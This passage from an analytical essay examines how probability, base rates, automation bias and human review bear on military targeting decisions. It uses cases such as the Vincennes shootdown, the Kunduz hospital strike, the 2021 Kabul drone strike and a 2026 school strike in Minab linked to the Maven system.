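In a puzzle by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, a cab hits someone at night in a city where 85 per cent of cabs are green and 15 per cent are blue. A witness says that the cab was blue, and tests show that the witness identifies each colour correctly 80 per cent of the time. Most people put the chance that the cab was blue at about 80 per cent, which ignores the base rate, the share of cabs that are blue. Bayes' theorem gives 0.12 / (0.12 + 0.17), or 41 per cent. An officer who hears that a reliable informant has identified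 a fighter may make the same mistake by ignoring how few people in the town are fighters.

Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, in *How to Improve Bayesian Reasoning Without Instruction* (1995), found that people solved Bayesian problems correctly 16 per cent of the time when the figures were percentages and 46 per cent of the time when they were counts of cases, so more than half of the answers were wrong even with counts. A briefing could use counts by telling a crew that of every 29 people a particular informant names, about 12 are fighters.

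The friendly-fire experiment suggests that people also learn base rates from experience, but they rely on recent experience, which may not be representative. Someone can ignore a base rate given in a briefing and still give too much weight to the last ten people at the gate.

Calibration has proved hard to teach. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) reports an experiment in which 300 novices judged the probability that images of white blood cells showed cancer. At first they were right about 70 per cent of the time, yet nearly half of their answers were 10 per cent or lower, or 90 per cent or higher. According to the study's model, when they gave a probability of 90 per cent, the actual probability of cancer was only about two in three.

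The novices then practised with one of three displays from the same software, which was right 94 per cent of the time. One display gave cautious probabilities, lower than the software's accuracy warranted. Another gave well-calibrated probabilities, mostly close to 0 or 100 per cent, and the third gave only the answer. In a later test without the software, only the people who had used the cautious display had become much better calibrated. When they said they were 90 per cent sure, they were now right about 77 per cent of the time. They had mostly learned to state less confidence, since their accuracy improved no more than the other groups' did.

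According to earlier research that the study reviews, learning the right answer after each case does not by itself improve calibration. Expert instruction combined with feedback on a person's own pattern of errors has improved it, but estimating that pattern often takes 100 or more judgements with known answers. An army could collect that many from analysts who label archived images, but would struggle to do so for judgements of intent. It is also unknown whether the gains would carry over from judging blood cells to judging people under surveillance.

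### HMS Gloucester and the missile

The best-known story of military intuition comes from the 1991 Gulf War. On 25 February the British destroyer HMS Gloucester detected a fast contact 21 miles away, leaving the Kuwaiti coast. According to the official despatch in The Gazette, the British state's journal of record, the operations room crew took less than a minute to judge it a Silkworm anti-ship missile. Gloucester, which was near an American battleship, fired two missiles and destroyed it.

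The despatch omits that the officer responsible, Michael Riley, felt almost at once that the contact was a missile but could not say why. Klein, who interviewed him, describes the decision in *Sources of Power* (1998). American A-6 aircraft often returned from missions along the same route, and a Silkworm looked much like one of them on radar. Riley thought that the contact had accelerated, but the recordings showed no acceleration. Klein's explanation is that the missile flew lower than the A-6s and so first appeared on radar further from the coast, which made it seem unusually fast.

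If Klein is right, Riley had picked up a real cue without knowing it, just as the nurses did. He had also had practice, because the ship spent 53 days and nights in defence watches and controlled allied aircraft, according to the captain's award citation in The Gazette. The crew had therefore seen a great deal of friendly traffic, so something that broke the usual pattern could stand out.

But Klein worked out the explanation knowing that the contact had been a missile. If it had been an A-6, Riley's feeling of certainty would now be a standard example of overconfidence. One hit is also weak evidence of skill, because an officer with a very low cutoff for firing would have fired too. The better evidence is that the ship had let the A-6s pass for weeks. Riley may have had help. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* describes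 how the crew of an A-6 saw two missiles launched and reported the plumes. If that warning reached Gloucester in time, Riley was not relying on a blip alone.

### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by military and civilian aircraft. The U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) found that the captain, Will Rogers, had about three minutes and 40 seconds between noticing that the aircraft might be a threat and deciding to fire.

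The crew's first error was misidentifying the aircraft. An operator picked up a radio signal associated with Iranian F-14 fighters and announced that the aircraft was an F-14. The airliner never sent that signal. The operator had left his equipment trained on the airfield for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so the signal may have come from a military aircraft on the ground. One officer suggested that the contact might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the room disputed the F-14 identification.

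Then, about half a minute before the decision, another crew member began reporting that the aircraft was descending, as an attacker might, although the ship's system showed it climbing throughout. Navy medical experts told the investigators that this man, convinced he was tracking an F-14, had unconsciously distorted the data to fit that belief. They called this "scenario fulfillment".

That usual reading of the case is a hypothesis. The investigators also thought that he might have misread his display, or read out ranges that others took for altitudes. Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* gives another explanation, that the computer had changed the aircraft's track number and given the old one to an American jet. When Rogers asked about the old number, he got a correct report of the jet, which was descending. *The Vicennes incident* examines the same mix-up. If it explains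 the error, the display was a bigger problem than the crew's psychology.

Rogers listed more than a dozen reasons for believing the aircraft hostile, and many of them fitted an airliner equally well. It had taken off from Bandar Abbas, it was heading towards the ship, and it did not answer warnings, probably because its pilot was busy with air traffic control. It was a little over three miles from the centre of its air corridor, but still inside it. It emitted no fighter radar signals, which Rogers discounted because an F-14 can fly with its radar off. The captain of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, took the lack of radar signals as a sign that the aircraft was civilian. He also saw it climbing and concluded that it was an airliner, but he said nothing because he assumed that Vincennes had better information.

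The investigators and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff disagreed about how much the errors mattered. The investigators thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the ship's system. The chairman, reviewing their report, wrote that an unidentified aircraft closing on the ship would have looked threatening even if the crew had known its correct altitude. The ship was under attack in a region with more than 1,000 commercial flights a week. In his view, the crew's low cutoff for judging an aircraft hostile under attack contributed more to the shooting than their poor discrimination did. Both he and the investigators concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably and that nobody was culpable.

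### The hospital in Kunduz

On 3 October 2015, the crew of an American AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, although it had correct information about its intended target. The gunship was supporting Afghan forces who wanted to attack a building held by the Taliban. *Targeting, the Law of War, and the Uniform Code of Military Justice* (Meier and Hill, 2018) describes the sequence of events, based on U.S. Central Command's *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*.

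The coordinates led the crew to an open field. The crew then looked for a building that matched a description from Afghan troops, relayed by an American controller on the ground. It settled on a trauma centre run by Médecins Sans Frontières, a large compound about 400 metres from the real target. A camera operator on the crew noticed that another building also fitted the description. After several attempts to clear up the confusion over the radio, the crew settled on the hospital again.

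A description is evidence only to the extent that it rules out other buildings. If five buildings in view match it, each has about a 20 per cent chance of being the target. The camera operator's remark showed that at least two matched, which should have cut the crew's confidence to 50 per cent at most. The coordinates had already failed, so the crew had no other evidence that the hospital was the target.

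The gunship opened fire at 2:08 a.m. Hospital staff reached American officials at about 2:19, but the firing continued until about 2:38 because it took that long to establish which aircraft was attacking what. Doctors Without Borders (2016) counts 42 dead, 14 of them its staff.

The inquiry into the hospital attack blamed human error, made worse by failures of procedure and equipment. Fatigue and a high pace of operations also contributed. *Human Error Mostly to Blame for Deadly Hospital Attack* (Hlad, 2015) reports that the gunship had taken off 69 minutes early. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, said it left without its normal briefing or the list of protected sites that would have shown the hospital. Unlike the Vincennes inquiry, this one found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of war. Sixteen people received administrative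 punishments, but none faced a criminal trial, because the errors were unintentional.

### The white Corolla in Kabul

Lack of time is a weaker explanation for the drone strike of 29 August 2021 in Kabul. American forces were evacuating people from the airport, where a bombing had killed 13 service members and many Afghans three days earlier. General Kenneth McKenzie said in a briefing that more than 60 intelligence reports of imminent threats had come in over 36 hours (U.S. Central Command, 2021). Several mentioned a white Toyota Corolla.

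At 8:52 that morning, a white Corolla stopped at a compound that analysts linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of the Islamic State. As many as six drones had been watching the compound, and the Americans followed the car for the next eight hours. They saw men collect a bag, pick up passengers, visit offices, and load the boot with objects that analysts took for explosives. At 4:53 p.m., a missile destroyed the car in a courtyard and killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, was an aid worker, and one of the offices belonged to an aid organization.

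The Department of the Air Force Inspector General's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021) blamed "execution errors" combined with breakdowns in communication and confirmation bias, the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes. For example, a computer bag caught the analysts' attention because one had featured in the airport bombing, according to the inspector general, Sami Said, quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *‘Confirmation Bias’ Cited in Erroneous Strike That Killed 10 Civilians in Afghanistan*.

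Long surveillance can make analysts more confident that a target is hostile without giving them any real evidence. Suppose the stop at the compound made it 10 per cent likely that the driver was an attacker, or odds of 1 to 9. The analysts then watch him do five ordinary things, such as loading the boot. If they think an attacker is twice as likely as anyone else to do each one, the odds rise to 32 to 9, or 78 per cent. But if aid workers do these things just as often as attackers, the acts are not evidence that he is an attacker, and the probability is still 10 per cent. McKenzie offered the eight hours of surveillance as proof that the strike "was not a rushed strike", but they helped only if somebody was asking what an aid worker's day would look like.

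The explosion was bigger than the missile alone should have caused, and officials took this as a sign of explosives in the car. Later analysis found that the most likely cause was a propane tank behind the car. Kahneman and Klein warn about this kind of misleading feedback. Without an investigation into the reports of civilian deaths, the strike cell would have wrongly concluded that it had interpreted the bags and boots correctly.

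Said's inquiry found no violation of the law, since those involved had reason to believe a threat was imminent and did believe it. According to CBS News, it recommended a "red team" to argue against the prevailing interpretation. Such a team would improve discrimination if it sent people back to the evidence, but would only raise the cutoff if it just made everyone more hesitant. Said told reporters that careful study of the video showed signs of a child at the compound two minutes before the strike.

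### What people add

Defenders of human judgement often argue that people can notice things that no sensor was designed to record. The nurses who recognized infections support this, and perhaps Riley does too. In two of the disasters, people made correct observations that didn't change the decision. An officer on Vincennes raised the possibility that the aircraft was commercial, the captain of Sides recognized that it was, and the camera operator over Kunduz found the right building. People also miss things in plain sight, such as the child in Kabul or the shepherd whom Maven later found in under a second.

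Statistical formulas often judge more accurately than experts, even when they use less information. Kahneman and Klein cite a review of 136 studies, mostly in psychology and medicine. Formulas did better in 63 of them, experts did better in eight, and the rest showed no difference. The formulas' main advantage is consistency, since a person may judge the same case differently on two occasions. But building a good formula requires a reliable record of outcomes, many similar cases and stable conditions, and people need similar conditions to develop expertise. An army that seldom learns whom it has killed therefore has little reason to trust either a formula or its experts' judgement.

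The claim that people understand why others act has weaker support. It is true in ordinary life, where a villager can usually tell why a neighbour is digging. The shooting experiments do not test it, because participants judge what a man is holding, not what he intends. In Paktika, Mosul and Kabul, trained people watched ordinary behaviour from a distance and inferred a hostile purpose. They lacked knowledge of local life, which people have to learn. A fair test would be to show analysts archived video of people whose purposes investigators later established, and count how often the analysts were right.

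People can sometimes recognize surrender over a video feed. In 1991, Iraqi soldiers on Faylaka Island waved white cloths at an unarmed American drone, and the sailors watching its video understood that they were surrendering. This is only an anecdote, and the signal was obvious. A man who drops his rifle but walks forward with one hand hidden is harder to judge, for people as well as software.

The law also requires more than recognition. In February 2007 the crew of an American Apache helicopter in Iraq understood that two men wanted to surrender and reported it. A military lawyer advised that the men could not surrender to an aircraft and were still valid targets, and the crew killed them.

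## What happens when people and machines decide together

Armies that use targeting software usually leave final approval to a person, partly because they expect that person to catch the software's mistakes. Premise 3 then depends on how reliable the person and the software are together, which can't be determined by testing each separately. A careful reviewer can add almost nothing to good software, and sometimes the two together do worse than one of them would alone.

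### When a second check removes errors

Suppose software flags 100 targets and 10 of them are wrong. A reviewer with information the software did not use, such as drone video from that morning, catches 7 of the 10 errors, leaving 3. Another reviewer has only the file the software used, including an old photograph, and catches 1, leaving 9. The second reviewer may be just as careful, but is relying on the same evidence that produced the software's errors.

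The result depends on one quantity, the share of the machine's errors that the reviewer misses:

errors left = machine's errors × share the reviewer misses

For the first reviewer this is 10 × 0.3, and for the second 10 × 0.9. A reviewer's overall accuracy is a poor guide to that share, because someone who approved all 100 targets without reading the files would be right 90 per cent of the time but catch none of the errors. Agreement rates are also a poor guide, because a reviewer who nearly always agrees with the software may be confirming good work or may not be checking it.

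An army can plant errors to measure directly what share its reviewers catch. It could add 20 files to the queue on former bases that it knows are in civilian use, and count how many the reviewers reject. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, by adding images of weapons to X-ray scans.

Reviewers also reject some lawful targets. If the first reviewer rejects 9 of the 90 lawful ones, 81 lawful targets and 3 mistakes remain, and precision rises from 90 to 96 per cent. The review prevents seven mistaken attacks but also nine correct ones. By the threshold formula, it is worthwhile if 7C is greater than 9B, which means a mistaken attack must be more than about 1.3 times as bad as a correct one is good.

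### Too much trust and too little

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without the scrutiny it needs. It leads people to follow bad advice and to overlook problems that the machine has not pointed out. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, studied both errors with students in a simple flight simulator. When the automated aid failed to announce an event, the students who had the aid missed it 41 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for students who watched the same gauges without an aid.

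The opposite error is to reject good advice. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people who had watched an algorithm make mistakes became less willing to rely on it, even when they had also seen it forecast better than a person.

Both errors are hard to avoid because reviewers often can't tell who is right when they disagree with the machine. Suppose a reviewer working alone labels 80 of 100 targets correctly, a machine labels 95 correctly, and their errors are independent. They will disagree about 23 targets, and the machine will be right about 19 of those and the reviewer about 4. Always deferring to the machine gives 95 correct labels, the same as the machine alone, while never deferring gives 80. The pair does better than the machine only if the reviewer overrules it correctly more often than mistakenly. They will also both mislabel one target, and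 comparing their labels won't reveal that error.

In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) tested how readily people defer to a machine's advice. Participants saw a rapid series of aerial images, each marked with a symbol for friend or enemy. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to say whether it had been marked friend or enemy and whether to fire a missile. A robot gave an opinion, which was random, and they could change their answer. When the robot disagreed, they changed it in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50, even though the researchers had warned them that the advice could be wrong.

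The task was a hard test of memory, and it is reasonable for someone with a faint memory to consider a second opinion. The participants were also students and members of the public, not soldiers. But the result weakens the case for a popular safeguard, making reviewers commit to an answer before they see the machine's, because these participants had done so and still gave way most of the time. Recording the first answer may still be useful, because a third person can then examine the cases where the reviewer and the machine disagreed.

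In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Some then saw a suggestion from a human analyst or an algorithm and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm's advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. This suggests that a short introductory course might make an operator more prone to automation bias. However, the researchers did not assign people to different levels of experience, so something else about the experienced group, such as general education, may explain part of the pattern.

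Two studies from 2025 suggest that expertise offers limited protection against bad advice from a machine. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach and colleagues had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in images. Software advice improved their results overall, but in 7 per cent of cases they abandoned a correct estimate because the advice was wrong. Time pressure did not make this more frequent, though it seemed to make the errors larger. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors, all with 20 hours of training in AI, six cases and advice from a language model. The researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases for half of the doctors, whose diagnostic scores averaged 73 per cent, against 85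 per cent for the others.

*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) reviewed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination tended to outperform both, presumably because those people could tell when the AI's advice was bad. An army whose software outperforms its human reviewers should therefore not assume that adding a reviewer makes civilians safer, and it needs to give the reviewer something the software lacks.

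### The Patriot shootings of 2003

The Patriot is an American air defence system that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and classifies them. It can fire automatically or wait for an operator's approval. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

On 23 March, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry found that the classification criteria were very broad, covering missiles from around the world rather than just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado did not answer the battery's identification signal, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide, and fired. They had been trained mainly to recognize generic threats and had been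 taught little about false alarms. Some of their communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown the aircraft was friendly. The crew's approval was formally a second check, but it relied on the same radar track and missing signal as the machine's classification.

On 2 April, a Patriot system also shot down a US Navy F/A-18. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who writes about autonomous weapons, describes the incident in *Army of None* (2018). The system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, and an officer ordered the launchers made ready in preparation for firing. But the system was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready. No one made the separate decision to fire that should have come first, because the people in charge had misunderstood what their order would do.

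A Defense Science Board task force that reviewed the Patriot's performance for the Pentagon in 2005 pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so even very unlikely failures could cause deaths. Patriots engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles in the same war. If the system had mistaken one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms alongside nine true ones, so nearly a third of its alarms would have been false.

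According to the task force, the Army had trained its operators to trust the software. This suited a war with heavy missile attacks, in which most alarms would be real and hesitating could be fatal. But friendly aircraft vastly outnumbered missiles over Iraq, which made the same trust dangerous.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, a strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. The school stood next to a naval complex of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), one of Iran's armed forces. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) describes the weapons as two American Tomahawk missiles.

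Counts of the dead differ. Michigan Public (2026) carried a report in March that at least 165 civilians had been killed, and law professor Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, gave at least 175 in April. Later figures are lower. United Nations investigators counted at least 156, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026), and O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 156, including 120 children. Torpey counts at least 123 children.

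The building had once been part of the base. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), found that workers added separate entrances between mid-2015 and early 2016, and that a play area was visible by 2017. Torpey mentions a 2018 image showing brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and appeared on Google Maps.

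#### What officials have found

The most detailed official findings come from the UN's Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, which reported in September 2026. As Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026) relates, the mission had reasonable grounds to believe that American forces carried out the strike. It considered the school a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no evidence of military use. It concluded that the United States had neither updated its targeting databases nor confirmed that the building was a military objective, and that this went beyond negligence. In its view, the attackers knew of a substantial risk that they were striking a civilian object and acted recklessly. It classed the strike as an indiscriminate attack and a war crime. (Whether recklessness is enough for a war crime depends on the court;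 see "How much doubt the law allows".)

The United States has published no findings. According to an unnamed official cited by Michigan Public, a preliminary military assessment found American forces responsible. A formal investigation followed. President Trump first blamed Iran, then said in June that "nobody" had attacked the school on purpose. In October, Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) cited a Bloomberg report that the findings would stay private until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. O'Connor wrote on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released them.

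#### What the press has reported

Almost everything known about how the school got onto the target list therefore comes from unnamed officials who spoke to journalists. They say an analyst noticed and recorded changes at the site in 2019. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that the analyst used a digital tool with no link to the official target database, so the note never reached the people planning strikes. That database dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual data entry, and its replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the building's record.

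The Decoder also repeats a New York Times report that the images used were seven years old. If so, the images date from about 2019, after the pitch and the playground markings had appeared. Newer images might have made the school easier to spot, but the old ones may have been enough for a reviewer checking whether the site was still military.

A planner could have foreseen that some old entries would be wrong without knowing which. If 2 per cent of military sites change use each year, about 13 per cent of entries that nobody has updated for seven years are out of date. A list of 1,000 such entries would contain about 130 errors. Most of those sites might now be empty or serve another military purpose. A reviewer who compares each target only with its own entry will find none of the errors. The UN mission's finding of awareness may be consistent with the press accounts, in which nobody planning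 the strike saw the analyst's remark, because commanders can know that a list contains errors without knowing about a particular school.

American procedure includes an optional step called target vetting, which checks whether the underlying intelligence is accurate. The Decoder reports that it is unclear whether anyone vetted the Minab target, though a former senior intelligence official called it unthinkable to skip this step on the first day of a campaign. The teams that specialize in preventing civilian harm did not review the site. Torpey says that US Central Command, which ran the war, had cut its own team from ten people to one. At 15 minutes per target, that person would have needed at least 250 hours, or more than six working weeks, to review the 1,000 or more targets struck in the first 24 hours.

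#### Reliance on Maven

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, helped assemble the list. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how the system combined radar signals, images and intercepted communications into one picture, identified the unit best placed to strike each target, and suggested how to attack. The Decoder adds that the system included Claude, a language model made by Anthropic, which suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

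In a Bloomberg investigation of September 2026, which Torpey summarizes, officials involved in the Pentagon's unreleased review described three failures: bad intelligence, outdated satellite images, and too much reliance on Maven. The site was already labelled as an IRGC facility when it entered the system, which then recommended it as a target for the first day. Work on the target list took minutes instead of the hours it had once taken. Some users expected Maven to flag old records or contradictions in the intelligence, though it is not clear why.

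This resembles the flight simulator, where students who had an aid stopped noticing what it failed to announce. The lack of an alert is evidence that nothing is wrong only if the system would have flagged a problem. Suppose 10 per cent of the entries on the list are out of date. If the software flags 80 per cent of those and never flags a current one, an unflagged entry has only about a 2 per cent chance of being out of date. If the software does not check for old entries at all, the chance is still 10 per cent. A user who wrongly assumes that it does check, with that accuracy, will underestimate the chance that an unflagged entry is out of date by a factor of about five.

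Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies". It also said there was no evidence that its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of the data. On the reported facts, that may be a good answer to the charge that the software malfunctioned, but it is a weaker answer to the charge that users relied on it too much, because a company that knows its users approve targets in minutes has reason to tell them what its product does not check. After the strike, according to one person familiar with the work, Palantir added checks for inconsistencies and for facts that would disqualify a target, and these have reportedly caught some anomalies. TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026) notes that the company now emphasizes civilian protection.

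Earlier reports had mostly cleared AI. Gizmodo's *Outdated Targeting Data Blamed for Strike on Iranian School* relayed the preliminary view that old data caused the strike, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* called the initial speculation about AI wrong. The September account does not really contradict them. People created the false entry and failed to correct it, and Maven reportedly passed it along quickly and made it look as though it had been checked. Crootof also blames the Pentagon, and compares Minab with the strikes on the Kunduz hospital and the white Corolla in Kabul. People can make such mistakes without AI, so removing it would not by itself prevent another.

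### Maven and civilian harm in Somalia

One strike cannot show whether systems like Maven increase or reduce harm to civilians overall. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a study published by Airwars and The Intercept in November 2026, examines this question in Somalia, where American forces had been fighting the insurgent group al-Shabaab for years. Maven's algorithms arrived at Baledogle Airbase in December 2017, after training on thousands of hours of drone footage from Somalia. The study reports that harm to civilians increased after the system's introduction, and finds no evidence that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate.

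The military keeps secret how many of its strikes used Maven, so Shabibi could compare civilian harm before and after Maven arrived, but could not compare strikes that used it with strikes that did not. A before-and-after comparison is reliable only if nothing else important changed, and many other important things changed in Somalia.

The United States loosened its rules on strikes before Maven arrived. In March 2017, nine months earlier, President Trump declared parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which allowed commanders to follow less strict rules. Later that year his administration replaced Obama's guidance on strikes outside war zones. Either change could have raised the number of civilian deaths without Maven, and their effects would have overlapped with Maven's first months.

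The campaign also grew. US Africa Command announced 35 air strikes in Somalia in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. If each strike had carried the same risk to civilians, civilian deaths in 2019 would have been 80 per cent higher than in 2017.

Civilian deaths per strike are a better measure than total deaths, but small numbers make the rate unstable. Suppose 20 strikes killed 4 civilians before a military introduced a system, and 60 strikes killed 14 afterwards. The total more than tripled, but the rate rose only from 0.20 to 0.23 deaths per strike. At the old rate, 60 strikes would have killed 12 civilians, and chance could easily account for the other two deaths.

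The way civilian harm was recorded may also have changed. In 2019, Amnesty International published a detailed investigation of civilian deaths in Somalia, and the command began to acknowledge some deaths it had previously denied. Closer investigation can increase recorded harm even when actual harm has not risen.

Dividing by the number of strikes also has a drawback. If Maven found targets that analysts would otherwise have missed, it caused some of the additional strikes, and any account of its effects should include their victims.

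Maven may also have done little to raise or lower civilian harm in its first months, because analysts stopped using its first, flickering algorithms. None of these objections undermines the study's narrower conclusion that advocates lack evidence of reduced harm. However, the timing does not show that Maven raised the death toll.

A stronger test would use the military's logs to compare assisted and unassisted strikes of the same kind, in the same months and under the same rules. It would also need an accurate record of whom each strike killed, and American forces in Somalia often had no one on the ground to make one.

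### How software could reduce harm

The best argument for these systems is that they can give reviewers an independent check, which reviewers often lack. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts want software to compare every target with public sources such as Google Maps and send the anomalies to a person. Suppose 10 of 1,000 targets are out of date, and the comparison flags 8 of them along with 50 of the other 990. If a full review takes an hour per target, analysts can review the 58 flagged targets in 58 hours instead of spending 1,000 hours on the whole list. The school in Minab was on Google Maps, so this check would probably have flagged it.

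Software can also detect people whom a busy crew overlooks, as Maven did in the video of the shepherd. It also saves time that an army can use for verification. If a target file that used to take four hours takes ten minutes, a commander could give half the time saved to a second analyst with fresh imagery and still finish sooner. In Iran, however, the priority was reportedly a massive opening assault, and the pace left less time for confirmation. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that armies deploy these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible.

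Larry Lewis, who advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges. AI that merely copies existing tasks can produce these errors faster. Lewis thinks the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards, because an army that doesn't check can't know whether its tools help. He added that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them.

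## Whether statistics can justify killing a particular person

The law may require evidence about the individual, contrary to premise 4, which is that a probability can supply everything the law requires. Suppose an army captures a ration list showing that 100 men live in a walled compound, 95 of them enemy fighters and five of them labourers from a nearby village. The list does not identify which men are fighters, and they all wear the same work clothes. A sniper sees one man cross the yard and knows nothing else about him. The probability that he is a fighter is 95 per cent, which would meet most of the thresholds discussed so far. But the probability is the same for every man in the compound, including the five labourers.

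### The gatecrasher and the prisoners

Philosophers and legal scholars have argued about similar cases since the 1970s, mostly with courts in mind. In one, the organizers of an event count 1,000 spectators, but only 300 paid. There were no tickets, so nobody can prove that they paid. The organizers sue one spectator, John, for the price of admission. A civil claimant normally has to show only that the claim is more likely true than not, and there is a 70 per cent chance that John did not pay. In another case, 99 of 100 prisoners in a yard attack a guard, and there is no evidence of who held back. If prosecutors charge one prisoner at random, the probability of guilt is 99 per cent. Most of these writers think a court should not hold John liable or convict the prisoner.

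The probability is high enough in both cases, and courts accept eyewitnesses who are right less than 99 per cent of the time. So philosophers have looked for something that an eyewitness provides and a headcount does not.

One candidate is sensitivity, which means that the evidence would probably have been different had the conclusion been false. If John had paid, the organizers' figures would have been practically the same, but a witness watching the fence would probably not have reported seeing him climb it. In the compound, the ration list would be the same whichever man was crossing the yard. Video of the man loading a mortar would be sensitive, because if he were a labourer, the camera would probably have recorded something else.

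On a causal account, the test is instead whether the fact to be proved helped to produce the evidence. If John climbed the fence, that is why the witness saw him do it, but the headcount has no such link to John in particular.

In *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, Blome-Tillmann gives counterexamples to both accounts and objects that they make it impossible for a court to convict an innocent person without being at fault. On the causal account, an innocent defendant has no guilt that could have produced the evidence, so a court that convicts him must have lacked the right kind of evidence. In war, the same reasoning would mean that anyone who attacks a civilian by mistake lacked proper evidence, however careful they were. That is hard to reconcile with a law that judges attackers by what they could reasonably have believed.

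The philosopher Martin Smith's notion of normic support avoids this problem. Evidence gives a conclusion normic support if finding the conclusion false, despite the evidence, would call for more explanation than finding it true. If the witness was wrong about John, there must be some explanation, such as bad light or a grudge. No such explanation is needed if John turns out to be one of the 300 who paid, or if the man in the yard turns out to be one of the five labourers. A careful attacker can have normic support and still be wrong, for example when a man who seems to be aiming a rifle is really holding a camera with a long lens. However, Silva, in *Legal Standards of Proof*, discusses cases where purely statistical evidence does give normic support, and argues that such evidence can sometimes meet a legal standard.

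### Whether other evidence is any different

A common reply is that all evidence is partly statistical. *Statistical Evidence* (2013) defends sensitivity but concedes that calling an eyewitness 70 per cent reliable also relies on a frequency in some chosen group of cases. A drone's video feed has an error rate too. This means there is no sharp line between numbers and other evidence, but they still differ in what they can reveal about one man. The ration list gives everyone in the compound the same odds of being a fighter, 19 to 1, while watching one man can change his odds. If he is carrying water to the others, and labourers do that five times as often as fighters, his odds fall to 3.8 to 1, a probability of 0.79, which is below the 0.83 threshold used in earlier examples.

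The sniper therefore has a reason to keep watching, whichever account of evidence is right, and the verification duty requires it if feasible. This makes the pure case rare in practice. It arises only when an attacker can aim at someone but cannot learn more about him in the time available.

Unlike a headcount, a person's own phone or movement data is about that person, but the inference drawn from it may still depend on a generalization, such as the one reportedly used in Lavender, that people who often change phones tend to be militants. The strength of this evidence depends on why people change phones. If fighters do so to avoid tracking and hardly anyone else does, a man who changes phones is probably doing so because he is a fighter. If civilians keep losing phones in bombed houses, a change of phone is weak evidence. A recording of him directing mortar fire would be much better evidence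 on any of these accounts.

Weapons differ in the same way. Sari describes the Harpy, an Israeli munition that circles an area, compares radar emissions with a stored library and dives at the source when it finds a match. It recognizes an air-defence radar by its hostile emission, the feature that defines this category of target. A weapon with image recognition must rely on proxies. Machines can therefore gather evidence about a particular target, but some of it is much more direct than the rest.

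Soldiers rely on generalizations too. A soldier who shoots a man in enemy uniform assumes that people who wear it are enemy soldiers. Few people object, because civilians rarely wear the uniform, which makes it sensitive evidence. Being a young man in a hostile district is more like being on the ration list, and a soldier who fires for that reason has no better evidence than a program that flags the man for the same reason.

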